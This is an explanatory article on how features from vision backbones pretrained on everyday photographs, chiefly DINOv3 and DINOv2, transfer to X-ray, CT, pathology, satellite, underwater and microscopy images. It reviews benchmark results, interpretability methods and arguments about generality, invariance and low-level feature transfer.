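# What features learned on everyday photographs mean when applied to medical, marine, satellite and microscopy images

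## Backbones, features and scientific images

Hospitals and laboratories that analyse images by computer rarely train a model from scratch. They usually take a *backbone*, a large network that someone else has already trained on many pictures, and add a small part of their own that turns its output into an answer, such as whether a lung has collapsed or which species of plankton is shown. The earlier training is called *pretraining*, and the backbone's output, a list of numbers for each image, is called the image's *features*. The best-known backbones were trained on everyday photographs, and researchers disagree about what their features represent when the image is an X-ray, a slice of stained tissue or a satellite scene. Some think the features are general, some think only low-level structure such as edges and textures carries over, and some think scientific images need their own pretraining.

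### From an image to numbers

DINOv3, for example, a backbone that Meta released in August 2025, cuts an image into square patches of 16 pixels a side, so an image 256 pixels wide and high yields 256 patches (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025). The largest version has 6.7 billion adjustable weights. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and 40 successive processing blocks revise every vector using information from the others. It outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for each patch, plus one more that summarises the whole image.

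A single number in such a vector often has no simple interpretation. One explanation is that a network can store more properties than the vector has numbers by giving each property its own direction in the space of possible vectors. The term "feature" therefore covers directions as well as single numbers. If z is an image's vector and v is a direction of length one, the value of that feature for the image is z·v = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … .

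The weights start out random, and pretraining adjusts them. In *supervised* pretraining, the network learns to predict categories that people have assigned to images, as in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Later users discard the final layer, which outputs the category, and keep the rest. *Weakly supervised* pretraining uses captions or other text that already accompanies the images.

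DINOv3 is pretrained by *self-supervision*, which needs no labels because the training tasks are derived from the images themselves. Training takes two large crops and eight small ones from each image. A "student" network learns to give its crops a summary that matches the one a "teacher" network gives to other crops of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The student also learns to predict the teacher's vectors for patches that are hidden from it. Patch vectors lost their local precision in long runs, so a third objective, added late in training, keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. Most of the training data was a set of 1,689 million images, which Meta selected for even coverage from about 17 billion on public Instagram posts.

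Training a network to produce similar features for two crops of the same picture teaches it to ignore whatever differs between them, including position and apparent size. This is reasonable for photographs but may be wrong for scientific images.

### Reusing and scoring features

Reusing a backbone takes the least computation when its weights are left unchanged and the user works with the *frozen features*. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, s = w·z + b, and the user trains only w and b. Nearest-neighbour search needs no training. It finds the labelled images whose feature vectors are closest to the new image's and takes a vote among their labels. With features from a shortened DINOv3 training run, the linear probe classified 87.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and nearest-neighbour search 84.6%. Frozen features also save computation because one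 pass through the backbone can serve several tasks at once, according to Meta's announcement, *DINOv3* (2025).

*Fine-tuning* continues training the backbone's weights on the new task. This often raises the score, but the score then reflects both the new training and the pretraining, so frozen features are a cleaner test of what the backbone learned in pretraining. Some backbones are pretrained on both everyday and scientific images. In *DaX*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from DINOv3's weights and continued self-supervised training on 104,569 pathology slides. They reasoned that priors such as how shapes group and how parts relate to wholes remain useful in tissue.

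Medical papers usually score a classifier by its *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. AUROC is the share of all positive-negative image pairs in which the classifier gives the positive image the higher score, with ties counting half. For example, three positives and four negatives make twelve pairs, and if the classifier ranks nine of them correctly, the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

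AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so it doesn't show where to put the cut-off between "diseased" and "healthy", and a cut-off can fail even when the ranking remains accurate. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) set one cut-off for all patients in each of two chest X-ray collections, aiming for a false-positive rate of 20%. AUROC was largely consistent across racial groups, but Black patients' false-positive rate for the label "no finding", where a false positive means a sick patient classified as clear, was three percentage points above target in one collection and five in the other. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers balanced the test sets for race, age and disease prevalence.

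### How scientific images differ from photographs

A typical ImageNet photograph shows one object near the middle, and the label names it. On a chest X-ray, the evidence for a collapsed lung may be a faint line near the edge of the lung. Pathologists move between magnifications, examining tissue architecture at low power and nuclei and dividing cells at high power. Targets in satellite images span an even wider range of sizes, from under a metre (a tree) to over a kilometre (a forest), according to *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024).

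Size in pixels is also a better guide to real size in satellite and microscope images than in everyday photographs. A photographer can step closer to a dog, so the dog's width in pixels reveals little about its real size. A satellite keeps to a fixed altitude, and each pixel covers a known width of ground, from 0.3 metres for the WorldView-3 satellite to 500 metres for the MODIS instrument. Pixels on a tissue slide likewise correspond to a known fraction of a millimetre, so a nucleus that looks large is large. Random resizing, a routine step in training on photographs, can harm features for cell images, according to *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025), a review of methods that characterise cells from microscope pictures. This may be because resizing teaches a network to disregard real size. Whether a network should use size depends on the task, however. Zhao and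 colleagues varied magnification between 2.5× and 20× in training because they wanted one backbone to work across that range.

Photographs have an up and a down, unlike tissue sections and overhead views, and features learned from photographs retain some sensitivity to orientation. *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification* (2023) measured how far an image's vector moves when one flips or rotates the slide. Vectors from a backbone trained on ImageNet moved much more than those from a pathology backbone. They also moved less for left-right flips than for upside-down ones, as one would expect from training on photographs, where mirrored objects are common and upside-down objects are rare.

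Images also differ in their number of channels. A photograph has three, for red, green and blue, and an X-ray has one. Microscope images have anywhere from one to dozens, each recording a different signal (Agrawal, Peters and colleagues, 2025, *CHAMMI-75*). *CHAMMI-75* collects 2.8 million images from published studies, covering 25 channel types. No study has all 25, and no channel type occurs in every study. The Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 channels, several of them in the infrared. To use a three-channel backbone on such data, researchers must either pick three channels and drop the rest, or feed the channels through one at a time and join the resulting vectors end to end. The second method keeps every channel, but the backbone never processes two channels together, so it cannot compute a feature for how they relate at a given spot. Brightness is also difficult to handle. Microscope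 pixel values can span several orders of magnitude, and most laboratories rescale each channel of each image by its own statistics.

In an everyday photograph, colour is mostly a property of the object. In pathology it comes from the stain and varies with the laboratory's protocol and the scanner. Underwater it depends on the water, which absorbs and scatters each wavelength differently over distance, so two identical corals at different distances from the camera appear in different colours in the same frame. *Underwater imaging without colour distortions requires RAW capture* (Akkaynak and Brown, 2026) concludes that a single global correction such as white balancing generally cannot fix this, because the error varies from pixel to pixel.

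*Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (2022) found that the image distortions used in self-supervised training on photographs are sub-optimal for tissue slides. It also found that randomly turning slides grey worked surprisingly well, even though pathologists don't see grey slides in practice. What looks natural to an expert is therefore an unreliable guide to what helps a network.

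### What it takes for a feature to mean something

Saying that a feature "means chest drain" can mean any of three things. The first is that the feature *carries information*, so its value predicts better than chance whether the X-ray shows a drain. The second is that the model's *output depends on it*, so changing the feature changes the diagnosis. The third is that *a person can name it* after looking at the images in which it is strong.

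Features can contain information that a linear probe doesn't use. Moving an image's vector z a distance t along direction v changes the probe's output s = w·z + b by t(w·v). The output therefore depends on v only if w·v differs from zero, whereas the information in z·v is there whatever w is. Glocker and colleagues froze a backbone trained on ImageNet, which had never processed a medical image, and trained a new final layer to predict patients' recorded race from chest X-rays. It reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the group. Even a backbone with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. Neither backbone can have learned to use race in diagnosis, so finding information in a model's features doesn't prove that the model uses it, although the model couldn't use it if it weren't there.

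Doctors insert a chest drain to let air out of the chest after a lung has collapsed, so drains and collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) tend to appear together in hospital archives. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a cue, which predicts the label in the data at hand but has no lasting connection to it, is called a *shortcut*. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) showed that performance drops when images with drains are excluded.

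In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used RAD-DINO, a backbone pretrained on chest X-rays, and kept its 768 features frozen. They took 600 radiographs, 150 for each combination of drain (present or absent) and collapsed lung (present or absent). They then subtracted the average feature vector without a drain from the average with one, and scaled the difference to length one to get a drain direction v. Collapsed lungs were equally common with and without a drain, so the effect of the disease should largely cancel out.

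To test dependence, they trained a linear classifier on 1,152 radiographs in which every image of a collapsed lung showed a drain and no other image did. They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of lung condition and drain. In the worst of the four groups it was right 33.3% of the time, against 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. Penalising the classifier during training for any dependence on v closed most of that gap. This is better evidence than the low score alone, which could have come from some other cue that accompanies drains. It also confirms the first sense, because a linear classifier cannot depend on information its features lack. The numbers are rough, since one patient in a group of 25 changes the accuracy by four percentage points, and 56% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

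Editing the image can also test what a classifier depends on. *RadEdit* (2023) uses an image generator to erase the collapsed lung while keeping the drain. If a classifier still predicts a collapse, it must be responding to something else. The edit requires a mask to protect the drain, because without one the generator removed the drain too.

The third sense needs a way to find directions that a person can name, and the usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*. This small network rewrites a feature vector z as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, set out, with the symbols simplified, it has an encoder and a decoder:

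f = ReLU(E(z − b) + a)

ẑ = Df + b

The encoder matrix E turns z into a much longer list f, with one number per dictionary entry, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per entry. It adds those directions up in the amounts that f prescribes, to give ẑ, an approximation of z. The vectors a and b are learned offsets. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

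The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the part of z that the dictionary does not capture. The second penalizes the sum of the entries of f, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

Fel and colleagues used that second kind on RAD-DINO, with 12,288 entries and k = 64. They kept the 120 entries that best separated collapsed lungs from the rest and had a language model describe what each one highlights. It described entry 216 as the slanting line of a drain or catheter crossing the lung, and gave nearly the same description when the prompt was reworded. Entry 216 was found without drain labels, whereas v was computed from them, so the two directions need not coincide. A dictionary may also spread one idea over many entries. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language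 model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) lists several for the placement or removal of tubes.

The name given to a dictionary entry is a hypothesis. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a coherent set of top-scoring images may not establish that an entry has any influence on the output. Stevens and colleagues test for this influence by suppressing the entry. They encode z, set the chosen entry to zero, decode, add back the original reconstruction error and compare the model's output before and after. If they didn't add the error back, a change in the output could come from whatever the dictionary had failed to capture.

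### Three mismatches and one abbreviation

*Out-of-domain images* are of a kind largely absent from the backbone's pretraining data. A *domain shift* is a difference between the images used to fit a system and those it is later applied to, for example because they come from a new scanner or a new sea. Either can occur without the other. If a laboratory has photographed plankton with one unchanged instrument for ten years, its images are out-of-domain for DINOv3, but there is no domain shift. Agrawal and colleagues include the converse in their tests. They fit a linear probe to images of red blood cells from a Swiss blood bank and test it on images from a Canadian one, which is a domain shift even when the backbone was pretrained on microscopy.

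*Out-of-distribution detection* is applied to one image at a time. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a statistical test that computes a score φ(x) for the image x and flags the image if the score falls below a threshold k. The result depends on the reference set that defines "normal". The test should flag every plankton image if the reference set is Instagram, but hardly any if it is the laboratory's own archive.

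Papers use "OOD" for more than one of these. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates *covariate shift*, a change in how images look while the classes stay the same, from *semantic shift*, the appearance of new classes. It classes domain shift as covariate shift, which it treats mostly as a test of generalisation, and makes semantic shift the main target of detectors. But *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes covariate shift, such as a change of imaging protocol or hospital, among the changes detectors should find. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) records the same disagreement in general computer vision, where some researchers count every covariate-shifted image as OOD and others count it as in-distribution. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD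 has no universal definition.

The disagreement affects how to read results, because generalising to unfamiliar images and detecting them can conflict. If a classifier handles a new scanner's images exactly as it handled the old ones, it has generalised well, but a detector that relies on its predictions has nothing to flag. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) calls the two goals fundamentally different. "Good OOD performance" on X-rays from a second hospital may therefore mean either that a system diagnosed them correctly or that it flagged them as unfamiliar and did not diagnose them.

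## The case that features learned on photographs are general

The boldest of the three views is that a backbone trained on enough varied photographs has learned most of the features needed to analyze any image. Siméoni and colleagues, who built DINOv3, argue that one frozen backbone can serve as a "universal visual encoder".

The argument starts with self-supervised training, which gives a network no human-chosen categories such as "dog". The network can do well only by finding regularities that connect one part of an image to another, such as an edge that continues past a gap, a surface that keeps its texture as it curves, or a part that usually sits beside another part. In a narrow collection, it can rely on shortcuts such as the typical background of each subject. As the collection grows more varied, fewer of these shortcuts hold everywhere, and the regularities that remain come from how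 objects and light behave. A road seen from orbit also has edges and a surface, and a kidney on a CT slice has a boundary. So a new domain requires few new features, and a linear probe can recognize its new categories by combining features the network has already learned.

Meta's experiments give some evidence that variety in the training images helps. Siméoni and colleagues trained one network for 200,000 steps on the raw pool of Instagram images, and another on a selection balanced by clustering so that common subjects no longer dominated. Balancing raised a linear probe's accuracy from 70.1% to 81.3% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species, but only from 84.8% to 85.4% on ImageNet. The extra variety therefore helped most with fine distinctions between unusual subjects, as the argument predicts, but because iNaturalist consists of photographs, the result doesn't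 show whether variety also helps with other kinds of images.

Siméoni and colleagues also claim that their training *recipe* is general, meaning that it works on satellite images when the model is trained on them. That could be true even if features learned on photographs were useless for satellite images. Their satellite tests are informative because they compared a model trained on photographs with one trained on satellite images.

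### Satellite images

Meta trained the satellite model on 493 million images from the company Maxar, in which each pixel covers 0.6 metres of ground. It is the same size as the photo-trained model and was trained with almost the same settings. Siméoni and colleagues froze both models and tested them on GEO-Bench, a set of six classification and six segmentation (pixel-labelling) tasks, and on three further tasks with high-resolution images. They compared the models mainly with DOFA and Prithvi on GEO-Bench, two backbones pretrained on satellite data. These had the advantage of being fine-tuned and receiving every optical band in the data, whereas the DINOv3 models received only red, green and blue.

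Between them, the twin models set records on 12 of the 15 tasks. The photo-trained model beat every earlier model on all 12 and the satellite-trained model on ten of them. On GEO-Bench classification it averaged 81.6, compared with 81.1 for the satellite-trained model and 79.9 for the best earlier model. On segmentation it averaged 75.9, compared with 75.0 and 72.9. Its largest lead over the satellite-trained model was on iSAID, which involves outlining objects in aerial images, where it scored 71.4 to 64.8. Its clearest loss was in identifying the causes of deforestation, where it scored 57.9 to 62.3.

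The photograph model had more pretraining than the satellite model. Its first and longest phase lasted a million steps, compared with 100,000 for the satellite model, and it had more than three times as many images. With equal training, the satellite model might have scored higher than the photograph model. Still, the result shows that a backbone can reach the top scores on most of these tasks without pretraining on satellite images.

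The order was reversed when the models estimated tree height. On Open-Canopy, a dataset covering 87,000 square kilometres of France, the satellite twin was wrong by 2.02 metres on average, the photo-trained model by 2.17 and an older satellite backbone by 2.42. On two other test sets, one from São Paulo, the photo-trained model did worse than even the older backbone. Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the benefit of in-domain pretraining depends on the task. They argue that training on photographs is enough for recognising and outlining things, but that measuring a physical quantity benefits from training on images from the particular sensor, whose brightness values have a consistent meaning.

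A backbone also cannot learn from photographs about wavelengths they do not record. On GEO-Bench's crop-mapping task, Prithvi scored 41.9 with all bands and the photo-trained DINOv3 scored 36.8. Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found the same division in *GEO-Bench-2*, an independent test of 14 backbones on 19 datasets. A photo-trained version of DINOv3 ranked first in classification and second on images finer than ten metres per pixel. But backbones pretrained on satellite data took the top three places on tasks that depend on bands beyond the visible, and on burn scars and crop types, models with all bands led those with only three by up to 10%. Simumba and colleagues fine-tuned every backbone, so their ranking is better evidence that photographs are a good starting point than that frozen features are general. When they froze the backbones instead, scores fell and more than a fifth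 of all pairs of models changed order.

In all of these tests, the small added part still learned from labelled satellite images. Faulkenberry and Prasad (2026), in *DINO Soars*, did without them. They used a version of DINOv3 that comes with a matching text encoder, so a user can type "road" and get a map of where the image resembles that word. They scored the maps by *mean intersection over union*, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over classes. On aerial images of Potsdam, the unmodified system scored only 27.0%. They then added a stage that cleans up and sharpens the maps, trained only on everyday photographs. The score rose to 66.8%, against 52.0% for the best rival, which had trained on satellite images without labels. The backbone's features therefore already separated roads from roofs quite well, but the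 link from features to words worked poorly on images taken from above.

The system's lead shrank on OpenEarthMap, where it scored 39.6% against 36.8%. Faulkenberry and Prasad think rural scenes held it back. In one scene it labelled part of a crop as bare ground and another part as grass, a mistake that two rivals trained on labelled satellite data avoided. They suggest that a model can't learn to tell crops from grass or bare ground from everyday photographs. If so, features learned on photographs are general for boundaries and familiar objects, but not for textures that photographers seldom need to tell apart.

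### X-rays, scans and tissue

Medical images are a harder test because many of them do not show surfaces. An X-ray adds up everything the beam passes through, and positron emission tomography (PET) maps how actively tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller versions of DINOv3 (S, B and L), which Meta had trained to imitate the largest one. They kept each backbone frozen and trained only a small part on top, usually a linear probe for classification and a light decoder for segmentation. For three-dimensional scans, they ran the backbone on one slice at a time. To classify a scan, they combined the slices' vectors into one, typically by averaging.

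The table gives the best DINOv3 score on eight of the tasks. The *Dice score*, used for outlining tumours, is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by their combined size. *Variation of information*, used for tracing neurons, is an error that grows when a program splits one cell into several or merges several into one.

| Task | Measure | Best frozen DINOv3 | Comparison |
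|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 14 conditions | AUROC | 0.787 | BiomedCLIP 0.777 |
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | AUROC | 0.871 | BiomedCLIP 0.883 |
| Chest CT, 18 abnormalities | AUROC | 0.798 | CT-CLIP 0.731; CT-Net 0.629 |
| Keyhole surgery video, phase of operation | Accuracy | 77.3% | STSANet 79.5% |
| Capsule endoscopy, 11 classes | Accuracy | 77.7% | VAPCaps 99.3% |
| Lymph-node slides, cancer spread | AUROC | 0.840 | UNI 0.965; ImageNet ResNet50 0.842 |
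| Electron microscopy, neurons (CREMI-A) | Variation of information (lower is better) | 1.78 | CAD 0.57 |
| Whole-body PET/CT, tumours | Dice | 14.5% | VSmTrans 62.5% |

The X-ray and CT results are the best medical evidence for the general view. On X-rays, a backbone trained only on photographs roughly matched BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million medical images and their captions in research articles. On CT, DINOv3-B beat CT-CLIP, a model built for these scans, by a large margin with a linear probe and by 0.737 to 0.731 with a nearest-neighbour vote. Liu and colleagues note that CT-CLIP had only about 50,000 examples to learn from. The CT comparison therefore shows that a vast number of photographs can be more useful than a modest number of scans, but it doesn't show that scans have nothing to add.

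DINOv3 also did well at finding surgical instruments in video from robotic operations, where its predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 92.2%. The overlap was 64.0% when it had to identify the type of instrument. Features that capture object boundaries in general would produce this pattern, since a boundary is enough to separate metal from tissue but not to name the tool. On all ten tasks of outlining organs and tumours in CT and MRI, nnU-Net, a network that trains all its weights for the task, beat the best DINOv3 version by 2.7 to 12.1 percentage points.

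Some failures are weaker evidence against generality than others. In electron microscopy, even DINOv3-L had about three to five times the error of the best specialised method. Liu and colleagues suggest that its features are too coarse to follow the fine membranes between neurons. But the specialised methods were complete segmentation systems built for neurons, whereas DINOv3 had only a small trained part on top, so the gap reflects both the quality of the features and the amount of training.

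They attribute the PET failure to DINOv3 having learned about structure, whereas PET shows metabolism. Their results complicate this explanation. On the whole-body scans, DINOv3 scored 0.00 when it received only the CT images, which do show structure, and up to 10.9% when it received only PET. No rival was tested on CT alone, so it is unclear whether any model could have found the tumours there. On a second dataset, of head and neck tumours, DINOv3 did poorly but did not fail completely on PET. Its smallest version scored 40.1% with both kinds of image, against 55.9% for the best rival.

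Pathology provides the fairest comparison for the general view and the strongest evidence against it. Liu and colleagues cut each slide into patches, computed features for every patch with a frozen backbone, and trained a small network to weight the patches and combine them into one prediction. They used the same procedure for DINOv3-S, for ResNet50, an older network trained on ImageNet, and for UNI and CONCH, two backbones pretrained on tissue. UNI reached an AUROC of 0.965 and CONCH 0.961, while DINOv3-S reached 0.840 and ResNet50 0.842. If the general view is right, more varied photographs should produce more general features, but going from ImageNet to 1.7 billion images, with a newer training method as well, brought no gain on tissue.

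Larger models did not reliably do better either. On the lymph-node slides, DINOv3-B scored 0.805, below the smaller S version. The middle size did best on CT, and size made almost no difference on pneumonia, but in electron microscopy every increase in size reduced the error. Enlarging the input didn't always help: on the 14-condition X-ray set, AUROC peaked at 512 pixels a side and then fell. If the skill that grows with scale on photographs were fully general, we would expect it to grow on medical images too. However, all three versions were trained to reproduce the same teacher model's outputs, so these results concern network size and don't show what training on still more varied photographs would do.

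Liu and colleagues offer one hypothesis to explain the whole pattern. They suggest that DINOv3 learned shapes and structures because photographs on Instagram mostly show objects, and shapes and structures are what doctors look for on many X-rays and CT scans. Diagnosis from tissue depends more on fine texture and the look of individual cells. Their benchmark does not test this hypothesis separately from other differences between the domains, such as the specialised models available for comparison in each.

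### Animals under water

Marine biologists often have many images but few labels, so a general backbone would be especially useful to them. In *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*, Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3 on AQUA20, a set of 8,171 underwater images in 20 categories such as shark, coral, jellyfish and diver. They used a version with 86 million weights, which summarises each image in 768 numbers. To those numbers they fitted a *logistic regression*, a linear probe that turns its weighted sums into a probability for each category.

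Their main measure was macro F1. A category's F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most of the category's members and raises few false alarms. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of the classifier's positive calls that are right) and R is recall (the share of true members it finds). Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for each category, so the 10 octopuses in the test set count as much as the 538 fish.

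| Labelled images per category | Share of the training set | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 54.5% |
| 13 | 4% | 81.8% |
| up to 144 | 27% | 88.5% |
| all available | 100% | 91.5% |

The first three scores are averages over 100 random choices of which images to label. The best published result on AQUA20 was 88.9%, from a ConvNeXt network fine-tuned on the whole training set. The frozen features roughly matched this with about a quarter of the labels. Computing the features for the collection took 17 minutes on a laptop, and fitting the classifier took nine seconds.

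Rost and colleagues checked for some obvious ways the score could mislead. They found 94 of the 1,612 test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, but removing these lowered macro F1 by at most 0.06 percentage points. The classifier's mistakes were often reasonable. It confused corals with sea anemones about equally in both directions, and it mistook 16% of flatworms for sea slugs, which some flatworms have evolved to resemble, though the test set had only 13 flatworms. A second collection of sea-animal images gave a similar curve. Rost and colleagues also cite later tests by other researchers across marine habitats as further support.

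The study is narrower evidence for general features than its scores suggest. The ConvNeXt network was also pretrained on photographs, about 1.3 million of them from ImageNet. The study therefore compares two ways of using a photo-trained backbone, one pretrained on roughly a thousand times more images than the other, and it includes no backbone pretrained on marine images. AQUA20 is also not very far from everyday photography. Turtles, sharks and divers are popular subjects, each image is already cropped to the animal, and Rost and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the same pictures were in DINOv3's training data. Such an overlap could not have revealed the labels, but it would make the images less new to the model. The result applies more directly to large, recognisable animals than to plankton under a microscope.

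### Training for agreement between altered views

Holders of the general view also appeal to the way student and teacher networks learn to match their summaries of one image. In DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, as Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) describe in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, the training program also alters each crop at random. It resizes the crop, shifts its colours, and sometimes turns it grey, blurs it, mirrors it or inverts its bright pixels. The student network s receives one altered view v₁, the teacher t receives another, v₂, and training minimises a loss

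ℓ(s(v₁), t(v₂))

that is small when the two summaries agree. This makes the network *invariant* to the alterations: its features hardly change when the image undergoes one of them.

Ignoring changes in lighting seems desirable in almost any field. A fish is the same fish when a cloud passes over, and a fracture is still there when a technician changes the exposure. A backbone that has learned to disregard brightness and colour cast in holiday photographs should also disregard them in images it was not trained on.

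The same reasoning shows how invariance can do harm. Suppose that T is an alteration used in training and that a healthy sample x and a diseased sample x′ differ by exactly that alteration, so that x′ = T(x). If the backbone f is fully invariant, then f(x′) = f(x), and a linear probe gives both samples the same output:

w·f(x′) + b = w·f(x) + b

If a network gives two images the same features, no linear classifier using those features can separate them. In pathology, stain colour and the absolute size of a nucleus can both indicate a diagnosis. DINOv2's training matches views in which the same object can appear more than twice as large in one as in the other, which encourages the network to discard differences in size.

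The danger is smaller than it appears from the equation. The program alters a whole view at once, so when it enlarges a nucleus it also enlarges the neighbouring cells, and the ratio of their sizes stays the same. This invariance removes absolute size and colour but can leave relative size and colour intact. The invariance is also only partial. When Moutakanni and colleagues compared the feature vectors of 16 altered versions of the same image, the average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 would mean that all the vectors pointed in the same direction.

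Moutakanni and colleagues then tested whether the invariance matters. The alterations teach the network to ignore certain changes, but they also enlarge the training set with new variants of each image. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a version of DINOv2 in which all views of an image received the *same* colour changes. The network still trained on many variants, but the training encouraged colour invariance less. They trained both versions on ImageNet-22k, a collection of 14 million photographs, and used no X-rays or satellite images.

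The version with less enforced invariance did better on all four chest X-ray collections, by 0.5 to 2.3 points of AUROC, and at rating fire risk from satellite images, by 1.8 points of accuracy. It did 0.2 points worse at classifying aerial scenes. A version that used only cropping and hidden patches, without colour changes or resizing, beat the original on five of the six tasks. The differences are small but mostly in the same direction, so enforced invariance seems to have been a slight handicap outside everyday photographs. The X-ray results can't settle the worry about diagnostic colour because X-ray images have no colour.

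With enough data, the cropping-only version also reached 84.0% on ImageNet. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that the alterations help mainly by adding variety and only secondarily by producing invariance. This favours the argument that features are general because the training data is varied, and weakens the argument that they are general because of invariance.

Researchers who pretrain directly on medical images have met the same problem. Several of them use *contrastive* learning, which pulls together the features of two altered views of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo (2025), in *Stronger is not better*, found that the usual strong alterations do not always improve the outlining of structures in medical images. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Contrastive Learning for Retinal Imaging via Adjusted Augmentation Scales*, suggest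 that medical images, such as those of retinas, are so alike that a strong alteration may change an image more than swapping it for another patient's would. They found that the strength of the alterations needs tuning. *Mitigating Spurious Invariance in Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that stronger alterations made a standard contrastive method worse, and suggests that forcing the features of altered views to agree too rigidly suppresses subtle anatomical signs. These studies show that alterations suited to photographs can harm training on medical images, but they do not measure what a photo-trained backbone has lost.

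Even the tolerance of lighting has a limit, and it shows up under water. Colour changes in training apply equally to a whole view, whereas water also alters the relative colours within a picture, because its effect depends on distance. Shovo, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *AquaProbe*, use a simple physical model of it. In each colour channel c, the camera records at pixel x

I_c(x) = J_c(x)·t_c(x) + B_c·(1 − t_c(x))

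where J is the scene without water, B is the colour of the surrounding water and t is the fraction of light that survives the trip. That fraction equals N_c^z(x), where N_c is the share surviving each metre and z(x) is the distance.

Shovo and colleagues applied this model to 1,449 indoor photographs, simulating ten types of water at four ranges, and compared frozen backbones' features for the clean and simulated images. For DINOv2, the gap between the two sets of features, averaged over the simulated conditions, grew fastest between the third and fifth of the network's twelve blocks. In murkier water, the fastest growth came earlier in the network. CLIP and SAM, two backbones trained by other methods, behaved similarly, so the weakness is not specific to training for agreement. On real underwater scenes, frozen DINOv2 features with a simple decoder reached a mean intersection over union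 of 61.4%, and fine-tuning the whole backbone raised it to 71.8%.

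## The case that only low-level structure carries over

On a more modest view, only the first few layers of a photo-trained backbone carry over to scans and tissue slides. These layers detect features such as edges, simple textures and patches of colour. Later layers combine them into features for wheels, fur and faces, which don't appear in retinal images, so on this view their pretraining is of little use for medical images.

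Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) described the pattern behind this idea in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* Whatever the dataset, the first layer of a network trained on photographs tends to learn blobs of colour and *Gabor filters*, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular orientation and width. The last layer depends on the categories used in training, so features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

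The claim about medical images goes back to *Transfusion* (Raghu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). At that time, medical researchers usually took a *convolutional network* pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all of it. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each number in an early layer depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels, and numbers in later layers depend on gradually larger areas.

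### ImageNet weights against random weights

Raghu and colleagues trained each network on the same medical images, starting from either ImageNet weights or random weights, and let every weight change. One task used about 250,000 photographs of the retina to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. The other used about 223,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert to detect five conditions. They tested two standard networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and four smaller ones of their own design, the smallest with about a twentieth of ResNet-50's weights.

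Pretraining made little difference. On retinal images, it raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 96.4% to 96.7% and Inception-v3's from 96.6% to 96.7%, while the smallest network scored 95.8% with or without it. The smallest network's top five guesses include the right ImageNet category only 73.5% of the time, compared with 92% for ResNet-50, so performance on photographs was a poor predictor of performance on retinal images. On X-rays, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by about half a point for edema (fluid in the lungs) and lowered it by about one point for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but repeated runs varied by similar amounts.

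Few laboratories have 250,000 labelled images, so Raghu and colleagues repeated the retinal test with fewer. With 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. They attribute most of this gain to the network's size. ResNet-50 was designed for about a million images and is hard to train on 5,000. Two of the smaller networks reached 93.6% from random weights and gained only 0.3 and 0.1 points from pretraining. Even so, the pretrained ResNet-50 had the best score with 5,000 images.

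### Copying the lowest layers, or only the scale

Pretrained networks also learned faster, even when the final scores were almost equal. Raghu and colleagues used this difference in speed to find which pretrained weights were helping.

In their first experiment, which they called *weight transfusion*, they copied the first layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, filled the rest with random weights, trained the whole network on retinal images and counted the steps needed to reach an AUROC of 91%. They then repeated the experiment, copying one more block of layers each time, until they had copied the whole network. Copying the first layer gave the largest single increase in training speed, even though each block contains several layers.

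Next they filled the first layer with Gabor filters generated from a formula and left the other layers random. This network learned as fast as one with a copied first layer. So, at least for learning speed, the useful content of that layer was a set of edge detectors that can be produced without any photographs.

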